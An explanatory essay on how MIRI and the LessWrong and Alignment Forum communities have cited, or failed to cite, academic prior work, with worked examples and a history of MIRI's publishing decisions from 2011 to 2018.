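# How MIRI and the alignment forums have dealt with academic prior work

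## Who MIRI and the forums are, and what the dispute over prior work is about

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of its early theory came from outside universities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produced a large part of it, and other writers published more on public websites, chiefly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Critics, including academics, say that MIRI and these writers repeat or overlook what logicians, philosophers, economists and computer scientists had already published. Defenders answer that alignment theorists ask questions academics never studied.

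### MIRI and the three forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, the institute originally aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky came to think that aligning such a system with humane values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on foundational mathematics.

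Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, said in explaining the grant that MIRI stood outside mainstream academia and that its work did not always fall within any one academic subfield. A number theorist knows which journals to check before claiming a theorem, but researchers who draw on logic, game theory, philosophy and computer science at once have to look for prior work in several places.

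MIRI has since wound down most of this research. Its leaders lost confidence in their existing directions around 2020 and shifted much of their effort to public communication in 2023. MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. MIRI also changed its publishing policy more than once.

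LessWrong is the oldest of the forums. In *A Brief History of LessWrong*, Ruben Bloom (2019) traces it to Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others started in 2006. Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong in 2009 and seeded it with a long run of daily posts on how to reason well. Its writers are a broad community interested in human rationality, including alignment researchers. Activity fell in 2015 and 2016, and a team under Oliver Habryka took over the site in 2017 and rebuilt it.

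The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was much narrower. MIRI helped build it and opened it to the public on 18 March 2015, after several months of private use (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Its writers were researchers working on MIRI's technical problems, including Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein and Paul Christiano, who had all posted by the launch. Patrick LaVictoire, another of these writers, explained in *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) that many early users had come from LessWrong or from a closed email group on decision theory. One launch post was titled "Uniqueness of UDT for transparent universes". Its author could assume that readers knew UDT, or updateless decision theory, a theory of choice that LessWrong contributors had developed among themselves.

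LaVictoire also listed general mathematical logic, general philosophy of mind and general advances in machine learning as off-topic for the forum unless somebody applied them directly to a problem on MIRI's list. The rule kept a small forum focused, but it probably also gave logicians and philosophers with no prior interest in alignment little reason to visit, and they are the people most likely to recognize an old result.

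The Alignment Forum replaced that site. According to *AI Alignment Forum*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, it opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and fully launched on 29 October. The LessWrong team built it and still ran it in 2021. According to another page on the EA Forum, the team became Lightcone Infrastructure that year. According to the administrators' *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), between 50 and 100 members, mostly researchers at MIRI, university centers and AI companies, can post without review. Anyone else can submit a piece and get a decision within three days, and submissions appear on LessWrong in the meantime. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts, and the administrators hoped the site would serve as "the archive and library of the field".

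That hope was plausible for theory. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) sorted the field's output by topic and found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work as research preprints.

### What agent foundations research asks

Most of the dispute concerns agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on idealized reasoning and decision-making, done in the hope of making advanced AI systems understandable and safe. Researchers worked on idealized cases because nobody in the early 2010s knew how a superintelligent system would be built. On the web page for its research agenda, MIRI gives this as its reason for starting with basic concepts and theory.

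The agenda is a paper by Soares and Fallenstein, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Its longest part, on reliable agents, covers how an agent should model a world that contains the agent, how it should choose when others can predict its choice, and whether it can trust a successor that reasons better than it does. The remaining parts deal with agents that tolerate their designers' errors and with ways of specifying what people value.

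Another problem from the agenda, logical uncertainty, is a good example. Nobody has computed the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π. Almost anyone asked for the probability that it is a 7 would say one in ten, and it is hard to see a better answer.

Yet the standard rules of probability forbid it. They require that if statement A logically implies statement B, then B is at least as probable as A:

P(B) ≥ P(A) whenever A implies B.

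Let A be the ordinary axioms of mathematics, which our reasoner accepts with certainty, so P(A) = 1. Let B be the claim that the digit is a 7. The axioms determine every digit of π, because a long enough calculation would produce it. If the digit is a 7, then A implies B, so P(B) must equal 1. Otherwise, A implies that B is false, so P(B) must equal 0. A reasoner who answers "one in ten" therefore breaks the rules, even though the answer is sensible.

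The problem is that the rules assume the reasoner has already drawn every logical consequence of what it believes. LaVictoire called this impossible in any interesting case, even for plain arithmetic. Every real reasoner, human or machine, has limited time and must hold opinions about statements it has not yet proved or refuted. MIRI's researchers therefore wanted a replacement for the rules that would explain why one in ten is a better probability than one in two for the digit, and how that probability should change as the reasoner proves related theorems. The replacement would also have to cover famous conjectures, which no known calculation would settle and which may be neither provable nor refutable from the axioms.

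Philosophers called the troublesome assumption "logical omniscience", while people on the forums discussed the subject as "logical uncertainty". Someone who searches for one phrase can easily miss work that uses the other.

### What a citation of earlier work does

Suppose a forum writer posts a new rule for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, and a logician published nearly the same rule in the 1980s. If the post doesn't cite the logician, the logician goes without credit. That is probably the loss most people think of first when they hear of a missing citation. It is also the easiest for an outsider to dismiss, since the safety of an AI system doesn't depend on who gets credit for a theorem.

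The citation is useful even to someone who doesn't care about credit, because it helps readers find objections that other people have already made to the rule. Suppose a second logician showed in 1991 that the rule gives absurd odds for a whole class of statements. Readers who know of the first paper can look through the later papers that cite it and find the objection, while others will build on the rule until one of them runs into the same absurdity.

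Looking for earlier work also avoids duplicated effort. If the proof took the writer four months, spending an evening with the older paper would have freed most of that time for the next problem. Rederiving a known theorem does teach the writer something, but the field may miss out on a second result.

Finally, readers need to know what is new. Suppose the logician proved only that a rule exists, while the forum writer found an algorithm. Then the algorithm is the contribution, and the writer could make that clear in a sentence comparing the two results. Without it, readers who have never heard of the logician will give the writer too much credit, and a specialist who recognizes the old rule may stop reading before reaching the algorithm.

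A writer can do some of this without the rest. For example, listing forty references at the end of a post gives credit but does little else, because the reader still can't tell which of the forty came close to the same result or what went wrong with it.

### Where the checking normally happens

Academic authors do much of this work in a related-work section, where they name the closest earlier work and explain how their paper differs from it. The section is standard in computer science papers, while philosophers tend to spread the same material through the argument and footnotes. In either format, the useful part is the explanation of the difference, which an author can't write honestly without having read the earlier paper.

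In a literature survey, an author collects, sorts and assesses what others have written on a subject, so that later authors need not start from nothing. MIRI attached a more modest version to its agenda, an annotated bibliography of recent research in each area as of January 2015. A survey's usefulness depends on where its author looks. Kirchner and colleagues gathered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment preprints, so their survey covers alignment research, and a reader who wants to know what logicians had proved by 1990 needs a different one.

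In peer review, an editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who report on whether it is correct, whether it is new and what it leaves out. The author must usually answer them before the journal or conference accepts the paper. Referees miss things, and some ask for citations to their own articles, but the process makes specialists other than the author responsible for checking whether the result has already been published.

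In *Welcome & FAQ!*, the Alignment Forum's administrators argue that a well-designed forum, with immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality", is now a more promising way for the field to develop good standards than journals or conferences. They call this rating "peer review", and the quotation marks are theirs. A commenter can point out an overlooked paper within an hour, while a referee might take months. But no particular commenter has agreed to look for one, and readers can't tell from an upvote whether the voter checked.

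An essay on the EA Forum, *Against EA community received wisdom*, takes the opposite side. It argues that many communities have tried to design the best institution they could for finding the truth together, and that peer review is the one that spread to nearly every discipline and that governments rely on where they can. This is decent evidence that peer review is useful overall, but weaker evidence on missing citations in particular, since an institution can spread for many reasons. Some people in the field now want their own referees. The organizers of *An Alignment Journal* plan to begin with foundational research, which has mostly gone to the forum.

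### The charge and the defense

Some critics accuse alignment theorists of reinvention, meaning that they presented as new what academics had already worked out. Others make the milder complaint that the theorists had something new to say but hardly looked at related research.

*Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic…* reproduces a Twitter exchange in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, made one of the milder complaints. He saw "shockingly little connection" between LessWrong's response to his work and research on optimal behavior under partial observability, which studies how to act well when one can see only part of the situation.

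The different-questions defense is that alignment theorists study questions academics do not. On this view, economists did not develop their theory of choice for a machine that can rewrite itself and outthink its designers, so academic results leave the alignment question open and a writer may be excused for not citing them.

Either side may mean missing citations or missing knowledge, and an author can have one fault without the other. A theorist may know the logic literature well but leave it out of a post because the dozen expected readers know it too, which is easy to imagine on a forum that grew partly out of a private email group. Another author may copy a reference from someone else's bibliography without opening the paper, which makes the work look more scholarly than it is.

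A reference list therefore shows only whether the author cited the earlier work. Evidence of what the author knew has to come from other sources, such as earlier posts, the acknowledgments, a co-author trained in the neighboring field, or the author's reply when a commenter names the older paper. An author who knows the literature can add the missing paragraph in an afternoon, but one who doesn't must first read it or find a colleague who has.

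## How publishing on a forum changes what gets cited

On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, nobody has the job of pointing out related literature that an author doesn't know, so whether it gets cited depends largely on what the author, the author's friends and the first few dozen readers happen to know.

### From draft to comments

The forum writer with a new rule for assigning probabilities to unproved statements would probably start with a shared document and send the link to a few colleagues. Some posts get their closest reading at this stage, out of public view. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, wrote in the comments on *Review AI alignment posts to help figure out how to make a…* that he gives authors feedback on their papers privately. He said making it public might take him ten times the work, because he would have to write for readers of very different backgrounds and hold himself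 to a higher standard.

Private feedback is limited because the author picks the readers. Someone else in that discussion expected authors to seek too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use. A logician might recognize the rule from a 1980s paper, but the draft will probably reach a logician only if the writer already knows one.

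She then publishes. Neither forum requires a related-work section, so she can leave open how much of the rule is new.

A journal's referees would have pressed her on that. Shah said that referees normally decide quickly whether the work is new and important, then spend most of their effort on the details. The process is slow, and another participant said that a four-month turnaround counts as good.

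Academic referees also miss things. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* argues that a big machine-learning conference would probably give an alignment paper useful reviews, but few reviewers would read it as an alignment researcher would. A probability theorist might name the 1980s paper at once and still not see why anyone would want such a rule for a machine. Forum readers would see the purpose immediately, but most have never heard of the paper.

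Votes don't fix this. Readers can tell from a post alone whether it is clear and interesting, but they need to know earlier work to tell whether it is new. Someone who first meets an old idea in the post will reasonably take it for a discovery and vote accordingly. Adding a page that compares the rule with six older ones takes the writer several days and makes the post duller for most voters. One LessWrong commenter complained that writers there prefer to reinvent concepts because it is more fun and earns more karma, the site's voting points. The commenter thought that building on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work would have put alignment researchers several years ahead in their understanding of agency. That estimate is a guess, and the commenter had no figures on votes, but the incentive is plausible.

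A participant in the discussion of forum reviews wanted the forum to stop using ordinary votes to rank research posts. Readers would instead write structured reviews, and the site would rank posts by the reviewers' ratings and by how often later work linked to them. Someone responsible for the forum's engineering replied, admitting that things weren't working that well and inviting concrete ideas, but said their own main criticisms were probably different.

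The forum's best chance of catching an old result is in the comments, at least when many readers have studied the neighboring field. But Shah thought that comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were poor at engaging with the details of a post, and that the typical commenter didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine-learning paper. Commenters are presumably even less likely to catch old results in fields further from their training.

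### A theorem that the comments missed

A small example shows how a reference can go missing in front of a large and mathematically able audience. LessWrong writers use the name "conservation of expected evidence" for the following fact about a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

The probability you assign to something now must equal the average of the probabilities you might assign after looking, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of a disease. She thinks the test has a 40% chance of coming back positive, and a positive result would raise her estimate to 60%. Then a negative result must lower it to 10%, because 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3.

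Probability textbooks have a more general version, the law of iterated expectations, which holds for any quantity X with a finite average:

E[E(X | Y)] = E(X).

If X is 1 when the hypothesis is true and 0 when it is false, and Y records whether the evidence turned up, then the LessWrong formula for conservation of expected evidence follows in one line from the law of total expectation. But when an EA Forum contributor checked the original post, neither it nor its comments mentioned the law.

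Another contributor replied that nobody had reinvented anything, because the writers surely knew the theorem from ordinary probability theory and had only renamed it. That seems right, but a reader who knows only the new name may never find the general law, which economists apply to forecasts of prices and incomes as well as to yes-or-no hypotheses. That reader would have to work out how to extend the theorem to such quantities alone.

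Even when a writer cites earlier work, people who later discuss the idea may not mention that work. Charlie Steiner gave the example of a well-known LessWrong post about odd strings of text that make language models behave erratically. Readers who dig through the post can find references to earlier work on such strings, but people sometimes leave that work out when they talk about the phenomenon.

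References added in the comments are also easy to miss, because they sit below the text and people who read the post on its first day are unlikely to come back. Unless the author edits the post, later writers may link to the idea without seeing the reference.

Forum posts have fitted poorly into academic search tools. In January 2023, *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* reported that the forums had no easy way to cite posts in academic papers, though MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, already had one. Commenters thought it would be easy to generate a formatted reference but harder to get posts into Google Scholar, the search engine many academics use. The owner of gwern.net, an independent research site, replied that a few hidden tags on each page had been enough to get that site included.

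Google Scholar lists the later works that cite each paper. If the forum writer cites the logician but Google Scholar doesn't index her post, the citation won't appear in the list for his paper. He never learns that alignment theorists are using his rule, so he never tells them about the objection from 1991.

### What researchers have counted

The main attempt to measure this literature is the 2022 study by Kirchner and colleagues. They took the title and abstract of each forum post and each preprint (a paper put online before or without peer review) and converted them into a list of numbers, such that pieces on similar subjects got similar numbers, and had an algorithm sort the results into five clusters. After checking who wrote most in each, they labeled the clusters as follows:

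- agent alignment, on systems that act in an environment and usually learn by reinforcement;
- alignment foundations, which covers most of what MIRI calls agent foundations;
- tool alignment, on systems such as language models that turn an input into an output;
- AI governance;
- value alignment, on finding out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it.

The foundations cluster was the largest, with 988 pieces, most of them forum posts. A few people wrote much of it, including Stuart Armstrong with 154 pieces, Scott Garrabrant with 95 and Abram Demski with 94. The citation habits of perhaps a dozen writers could therefore account for much of what critics see in alignment theory.

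Kirchner and colleagues collected 1,679 papers that the alignment preprints had cited, but only to train a program to tell alignment research from related research. They built no matching collection from the references in forum posts, and they did not measure how well posts cite academic work. Their result also describes the field as of 2022, after output on the two platforms had grown from fewer than 20 pieces a year to more than 400. To test the critics' complaint, one would want to compare the number of academic references per post with the number per preprint on the same subject. Even then, someone would have to read a sample to find out whether the references were the right ones.

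*Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (jacquesthibs, 2022) reports that about half of the respondents seemed to use the Alignment Forum as their main outlet. The username belongs to Jacques Thibodeau, one of Kirchner's co-authors. The survey drew 22 responses, and some questions were optional, so "about half" means around eleven people, which is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

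In the written answers, one respondent wanted help with "finding if someone else already thought about the same thing but with different names", and expected it to save a lot of time. Others complained that relevant papers were hard to find and that their reading lists kept growing. At least some alignment researchers, then, wanted to read earlier work but couldn't find it or couldn't get through it.

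### The case for a related-work section

In late 2022, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, drafted an argument that the forums should expect posts to include related-work sections. He thought omitting them led to duplicated work and left readers unsure which claims were the author's own.

One of Chan's examples was a post in which Neel Nanda worked out how a small neural network does modular arithmetic, the kind of addition used on a clock face. The post had no related-work section. The other was John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would settle on many of the same high-level concepts. Wentworth had cited related work in physics and statistics, but Chan thought he should also have cited machine learning research on how neural networks represent concepts and whether different networks learn the same ones.

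Wentworth's case is harder to fix with a simple rule, such as requiring a "Related work" section. He could have met that requirement by listing his physics and statistics references under the heading, and a reader would still have needed to know machine learning to notice the gap.

Chan also had little patience with the reasons people gave for refusing. Some felt that such a section would force them to share credit with academics. He replied that a good one often explains why the existing academic work is bad. Others thought their topics were too unusual for academics to have anything to offer. Chan partly agreed. He thought that people who dismissed AI safety research as something already done in 1985 were generally wrong, and that the literature seldom contains the exact answer one is looking for, though it often contains useful ideas.

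### Whether theorists should write papers instead

In *Publish or perish* (2023), David Krueger, a machine-learning academic, recounted several conversations in which he urged safety researchers outside universities to publish at machine-learning venues. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that nobody had the time. He concluded that funders might have to make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read and assess. He also suggested, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing keeps competitors away, though he said he wasn't accusing anyone of doing this on purpose.

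David Manheim, who writes both papers and forum posts, sided with Krueger in the comments. He argued that most of the benefit of publishing goes to people other than the author, so an author who considers only their own interests will publish too little. He also thought an author could very easily mistake their work for progress when referees would quickly reject it as a duplicate of something the author had never heard of. And people who have never written a peer-reviewed paper don't learn how, so the next one looks like just as much work.

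Manheim and Issa Rice turned one of Rice's forum posts into a paper about why people work on highly reliable agent designs, an older name for much of agent foundations. Rice guessed that writing the post had taken less than 20 hours, not counting the reading and thinking done for a larger project, and logged 89 hours on the conversion. Manheim spent another 20 to 60 hours on it. By these figures, converting the post into a paper took at least five times as long as writing it.

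A good part of that time went into additional writing, figures and citations, which Manheim considered real improvements. He saw no such value in making the style more scholarly or struggling with the typesetting software. This is one paper, and people with more practice would be faster. Still, it suggests that making an academic version involves a fair amount of both the literature work that critics want and unhelpful formatting.

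The main reply to Krueger and Manheim was that formal publication would take effort away from research. One participant, who worked partly on neuroscience, thought that getting into a machine-learning conference would cut the research done on some projects by half or more. This person had published no reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work, but wrote posts for neuroscientists, emailed them cold and asked them to comment on drafts. The participant estimated that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas as a result than if the same effort had gone into papers.

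Manheim granted that this can work, but added that hardly anyone on the forums is so energetic about it, and that young researchers without a doctorate or a publication record would find it hard to get an answer. These objections matter more, because a norm has to suit the typical writer.

Steven Byrnes gave a more general defense when a LessWrong user asked for examples of ideas the site had reinvented. He argued that researchers have limited time to divide between studying earlier work and trying to work out the answer themselves, and that nobody should have to read all the literature before starting to think. He often assumes that he is reinventing something and goes ahead anyway. If a reader then points out the earlier work in the comments, he is grateful and doesn't think anything has gone wrong.

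Byrnes is right that the search has to stop somewhere, but his argument doesn't show where. Suppose an evening in the library has a one-in-ten chance of turning up a paper that would save four months. That evening saves about twelve days on average, so it is well worth spending, but the tenth such evening probably isn't. His defense also relies on commenters to catch what the author missed, and they failed to catch the law of iterated expectations.

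Another exchange under the same question concerned a post by Yudkowsky on why people trade. Daniel V complained that it listed several reasons without naming comparative advantage, the standard principle that people gain by producing what they can make while giving up the least of other goods. Garrett Baker said he would bet that Yudkowsky knew the principle. Daniel V replied that he wished the post had included it. Both can be right, but Yudkowsky's knowledge of the principle doesn't help a reader who wanted to learn more economics if the post leaves it out.

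### Holding academic papers to the same standard

By 2026 Chan was less enthusiastic about his own proposal. AI safety had become more academic, so he saw less need to push people toward academic habits. He had also reviewed for machine-learning conferences since 2022, and many of the related-work sections he read flagrantly misrepresented the papers they cited. Others read as if the author had seen only the abstracts. People had learned some names because the section was required, but they hadn't been made to search systematically or read what they found. Language models had since made it possible to write the section with even less reading.

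Chan gave no count of bad citations, so we can't tell from his account how common they are. People who disagree about much else do give it some support. A commenter under *Publish or perish* who wanted alignment researchers to compare their work with earlier research conceded that the machine-learning community is also bad at this. A physicist with a few peer-reviewed publications replied to the proposal for an alignment journal that he could recall only one useful remark from a referee, about a typo in an equation. These are anecdotes, but they give no reason to assume that conference papers meet the standard critics apply to the forums.

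Preprints offer even less assurance. Manheim recommended them as a first step because they bring many of the benefits of a paper without having to go through review. Nanda tried this with his modular arithmetic post. ArXiv, a preprint server, rejected a version he had printed straight from the web page, and then rejected a properly typeset one without giving a reason. Dan Hendrycks, another safety researcher, blamed the formatting for the first rejection and reported that one of the moderators had liked the content. Passing moderation would not have shown whether Nanda had found the closest earlier work.

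If a paper misdescribes an older result, a suspicious reader can look up the cited work, but a forum post with no references gives that reader nothing to check. However, a paper that confidently states how its method differs from an older one may persuade readers that somebody has already compared the two, an impression they wouldn't get from a post without references.

Chan still thinks researchers should have a broad sense of the work around their topic. But he has come to believe that junior researchers mostly lack the skills to get it, such as reading a paper quickly and checking that they have understood the idea. He would rather teach those skills, or write literature reviews himself, than add another formal requirement. This fits the difficulties Thibodeau's respondents described in 2022. Language models, which Chan worries about, can still be useful here. Although an author can use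 one to fill a section with papers nobody has opened, she can also ask it what logicians call her problem and then read their work.

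## What MIRI decided about academic publishing from 2011 to 2024

Most forum writers drift into their citation habits. MIRI's leaders argued about theirs in public, changed course several times and usually posted their reasons.

| Date | Decision | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Make no special effort to publish in journals | Journals are slow and costly, and fewer people read them than read websites |
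| 2012 | Write some papers, but do most research outside them | Papers reach busy academics and force clearer writing |
| 2013 | Cut public outreach and concentrate on mathematics | Mathematicians can take up a precise problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI |
| 2014 | Publish a technical research agenda | Outside researchers need to see which problems are open |
| 2016 | Add an agenda on machine learning | Advanced AI may come sooner and resemble current systems |
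| April 2017 | Keep new exploratory work private for the time being | Publishing it might speed up the arrival of advanced AI |
| November 2018 | Keep most results internal by default | Secrecy helps researchers concentrate and limits help to AI developers |
| 2023, explained in 2024 | Put policy and public communication ahead of research | Alignment research looks too slow, and governments have become more receptive |

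### The case for journals and the case against, 2011

In March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, a LessWrong writer who did not yet work at MIRI, argued on the site that the institute should publish in mainstream journals. He had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave morally, and concluded that on the most important issues the field hadn't quite caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking from around 2001. He didn't compare particular arguments, so readers had to take this on trust. But he partly blamed MIRI for the gap, because after ten years it had no paper in an established peer-reviewed journal. He thought a busy philosopher who had heard of Yudkowsky might reasonably decide not to spend time reading him.

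Muehlhauser expected journal papers to impress donors and academics, save MIRI from answering the same beginners' questions repeatedly, and attract help and criticism. He also expected them to make MIRI's writers use existing terms. His main example was *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2004 paper by Yudkowsky that cites no other work. It proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

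Yudkowsky gave the example of a person who wants a diamond and chooses box A, believing the diamond is there, when it is really in box B. He used the word "volition" for the sense in which this person wants box B. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers had a large and precise literature on the same idea, under names such as "informed desire".

He also complained that Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" for two things that philosophers distinguish. Telling the person where the diamond is corrects her mistake about means, but she still wants the diamond. A different upbringing might change her ends, leaving her with no interest in diamonds. An author who knew the literature would have had to explain why an AI should act on the second kind of change as well as the first. By not citing that literature, the paper missed a useful distinction and also denied some philosophers credit.

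Muehlhauser admitted that reading hundreds of articles is a slog. He suggested that someone who has important ideas but dislikes this work should find a partner who enjoys it. This could work well if the partner joins early, but a partner who joins after the argument is finished may do little more than correct the vocabulary.

A few weeks later he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, learned why MIRI did not push harder to publish, and posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (Muehlhauser, 2011). (SIAI was MIRI's old name.) He gave four reasons:

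- articles on websites seemed to get more attention than the versions in journals;
- journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise;
- authors had to get past biased reviewers and a general aversion to novelty;
- MIRI could more easily collaborate with, and influence, academics who had already cleared these obstacles.

One commenter replied that referees improve papers and keep authors honest, such as by preventing grossly selective reviews of earlier literature. The commenter said specialists can spot this selectivity themselves, but other readers need some sign that somebody has checked. Muehlhauser's list covered the drawbacks of journal publication and did not mention this benefit.

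By December he was executive director, and he explained his change of mind in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2011). He said that publication took four months to two years, and that in many cases most of the author's work came after acceptance, in adjusting sentences. Academics put up with this because they need tenure, he argued, but MIRI's staff didn't need tenure and wanted to solve hard problems quickly, so most of their output should be blog posts and working papers. He would still turn a working paper into an article when the extra effort and delay were small. He estimated that MIRI had ideas for 30 to 40 papers but lacked people to write them.

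Muehlhauser's model was the Polymath Project. In 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and by then Gowers was confident that they had solved it. Muehlhauser said that LessWrong's work on decision theory, the study of how to choose well, had progressed in much the same way, though not quite as fast.

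The comparison is weaker when it comes to recognizing earlier work. Gowers and another participant, Terence Tao, had both won the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics. If somebody had proposed a step that had already been published, one of the professional mathematicians would probably have recognized it. Muehlhauser mentioned no comparable specialists among the LessWrong contributors.

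### Papers for limited purposes, 2012

In June 2012, Alyssa Vance posted eleven objections on LessWrong to using academic papers to discuss MIRI's ideas. She left open whether MIRI should publish papers for other reasons, such as prestige. Some of her points, including the delays and the small readership, were close to those Muehlhauser had made the year before. She also argued that academia rewards conformity and that MIRI's ideas had come out of conversations and mailing lists, and she said she could not recall an academic paper ever persuading her of an informal philosophical argument.

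Her complaint about access is the most relevant to citation. Journals commonly charged readers without a university library $30 or more for an article, and a serious project might need dozens or hundreds of them. An independent writer in 2012 therefore had a decent excuse for missing a paper that was only available behind a paywall, but a much weaker one for missing a paper with a free copy online.

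Muehlhauser replied that he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts. He accepted that almost all of the research happened in conversations, email threads and forum discussions, but said that every new field starts that way. MIRI wrote papers to interest people who use peer review to decide what to read, and to show that it could do serious research. Writing them also forced him to be clearer and to connect his claims to the relevant literature, so that readers could check them.

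Review had significantly improved two of his book chapters. Still, MIRI would not bother with a journal that wanted 30 hours of revisions MIRI thought useless.

Another participant in the thread thought a literature review would keep Yudkowsky from spending time on something already worked out elsewhere. Someone answered that Muehlhauser and his remote research assistants were already handling that. Muehlhauser said Yudkowsky found it very difficult to write well-organized pieces with citations, and that Yudkowsky's papers still read like long blog posts.

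### The turn to mathematics, 2013

In April 2013, MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and put most of its research effort into the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name at the time for a self-improving AI with humane values (MIRI 2013). One reason was that mathematics gets academic attention more easily. MIRI's writing on strategy rested on assumptions about the future of AI that many researchers did not share, but a mathematician with the right background could quickly grasp a precisely stated problem and enjoy working on it, whether or not it seemed socially important. When MIRI posted a draft of one result on its blog, Gowers and several other professional mathematicians commented within hours.

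MIRI's decision to state its problems formally probably did more than any of its other decisions to expose its work to people who might recognize an old result. A general worry about machines that rewrite themselves belongs to no particular discipline, but once someone restates part of it as a claim about formal proofs, a logician can compare it with the theorems she knows.

Muehlhauser had meanwhile been looking for such connections himself, and in MIRI's *2013 in Review* he reported finding earlier related work for every open problem Yudkowsky had described. He named the philosophers John Rawls (1971) and Peter Railton (1986), among others, as sources of related work on the idea of acting on what people would want if they were better informed. He also named Jürgen Schmidhuber's work from 2003 onward on machines that rewrite their own code without losing desirable properties. Computer science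 papers going back to at least 2002 had dealt with "adjustable autonomy", a counterpart to Yudkowsky's problem of keeping an AI from acting on its own until people have reason to trust it.

He took this work as evidence that MIRI could present its problems in terms academics would accept, though he didn't think it had produced good solutions to them. MIRI's director knew by early 2014 that the problems had predecessors, but he listed them in a footnote to an annual review. Somebody who read only the write-up of one problem would not have seen the list and would have had to rely on that write-up to cite the same works.

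MIRI was also trying to spare its researchers the work of writing. A paper on self-modifying agents had taken about two months of their time. For the problem of how an AI should reason about a physical world that includes the AI, Yudkowsky put his rough thoughts in a Facebook group, and Rob Bensinger and others turned them into LessWrong posts. In the same review, Muehlhauser listed paper bibliographies among the tasks that operations staff could mostly handle. That makes sense if the researcher has already picked the relevant works and the staff only format the list. If the staff also do the searching, the researcher may never read a paper that would have changed the theory.

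MIRI also needed to write more clearly. The leading researchers it hoped to work with most often complained to Muehlhauser that its work was too informal or too unclear to follow without more effort than they were willing to make. Specialists who stopped reading a paper early couldn't tell MIRI if a result later in it was already known.

### Two research agendas, 2014 and 2016

MIRI went further in the same direction in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (MIRI, 2014), where it left most outreach to university centers and other groups and promised to invest more in technical research. According to its *2014 review* (2015), MIRI released 14 technical papers and reports that year, including Soares and Fallenstein's overview of the agent foundations agenda.

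The agenda gave outsiders one document to read in place of years of forum posts. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, the announcement on the EA Forum, described it as written mainly for technical readers, including AI scientists. A logician could now look up a problem in the agenda and check whether MIRI was repeating old work, though the bibliography was less help because it concentrated on recent research.

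When Soares became executive director in 2015, he told EA Forum readers that the biggest change under him would probably be something like "more engagement with the academic mainstream". In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. MIRI's staff were coming to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, might arrive sooner than they had assumed, and that if it did, it would probably have more in common with the machine learning systems of the day.

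The new agenda probably made prior work easier to find, because alignment researchers who write about learning systems can start with papers from the large machine-learning conferences. Agent foundations has no comparable starting point. MIRI also received criticism from outside specialists in 2016, when Open Philanthropy's reviewers examined several of its papers.

### Keeping research private, 2017 and 2018

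The belief that AGI might come sooner also gave MIRI a reason to publish less. In April 2017, its staff announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that some new, exploratory research would stay private until at least late that year. They feared that publishing it might bring AGI slightly closer and leave less time for alignment. Keeping it private would also save researchers from weighing the dangers of every new result.

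Soares expected fewer new public results in 2017 than in the previous two years. MIRI had rated its progress on logical uncertainty and a related problem at 5 in both 2015 and 2016, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and he predicted a 2 for 2017. The staff also noted that writing for outsiders takes up researchers' time, but conceded that the writing and the resulting papers are often worth that time.

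In November 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private. Nate Soares explained that they would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning MIRI would release them only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Most of his case depends on what he called deconfusion, research that lets people think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense.

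His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the clearer concepts that mathematicians had worked out. He thought that ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a goal were still about as poorly understood as infinity was around 1700.

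Soares concluded from this that pushing MIRI's current work on other people would do little good. He compared the work to the hundreds of pages of notes in which Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed those notes into a few equations, and most scientists could safely skip the notes and wait for the equations.

Both examples also support reading other people's work. Soares got over his confusion about infinity because mathematicians had published their concepts, and Maxwell could condense Faraday's notes because he had read them. If MIRI's work was at the stage of Faraday's notes, the person to condense it might well have been someone outside the institute.

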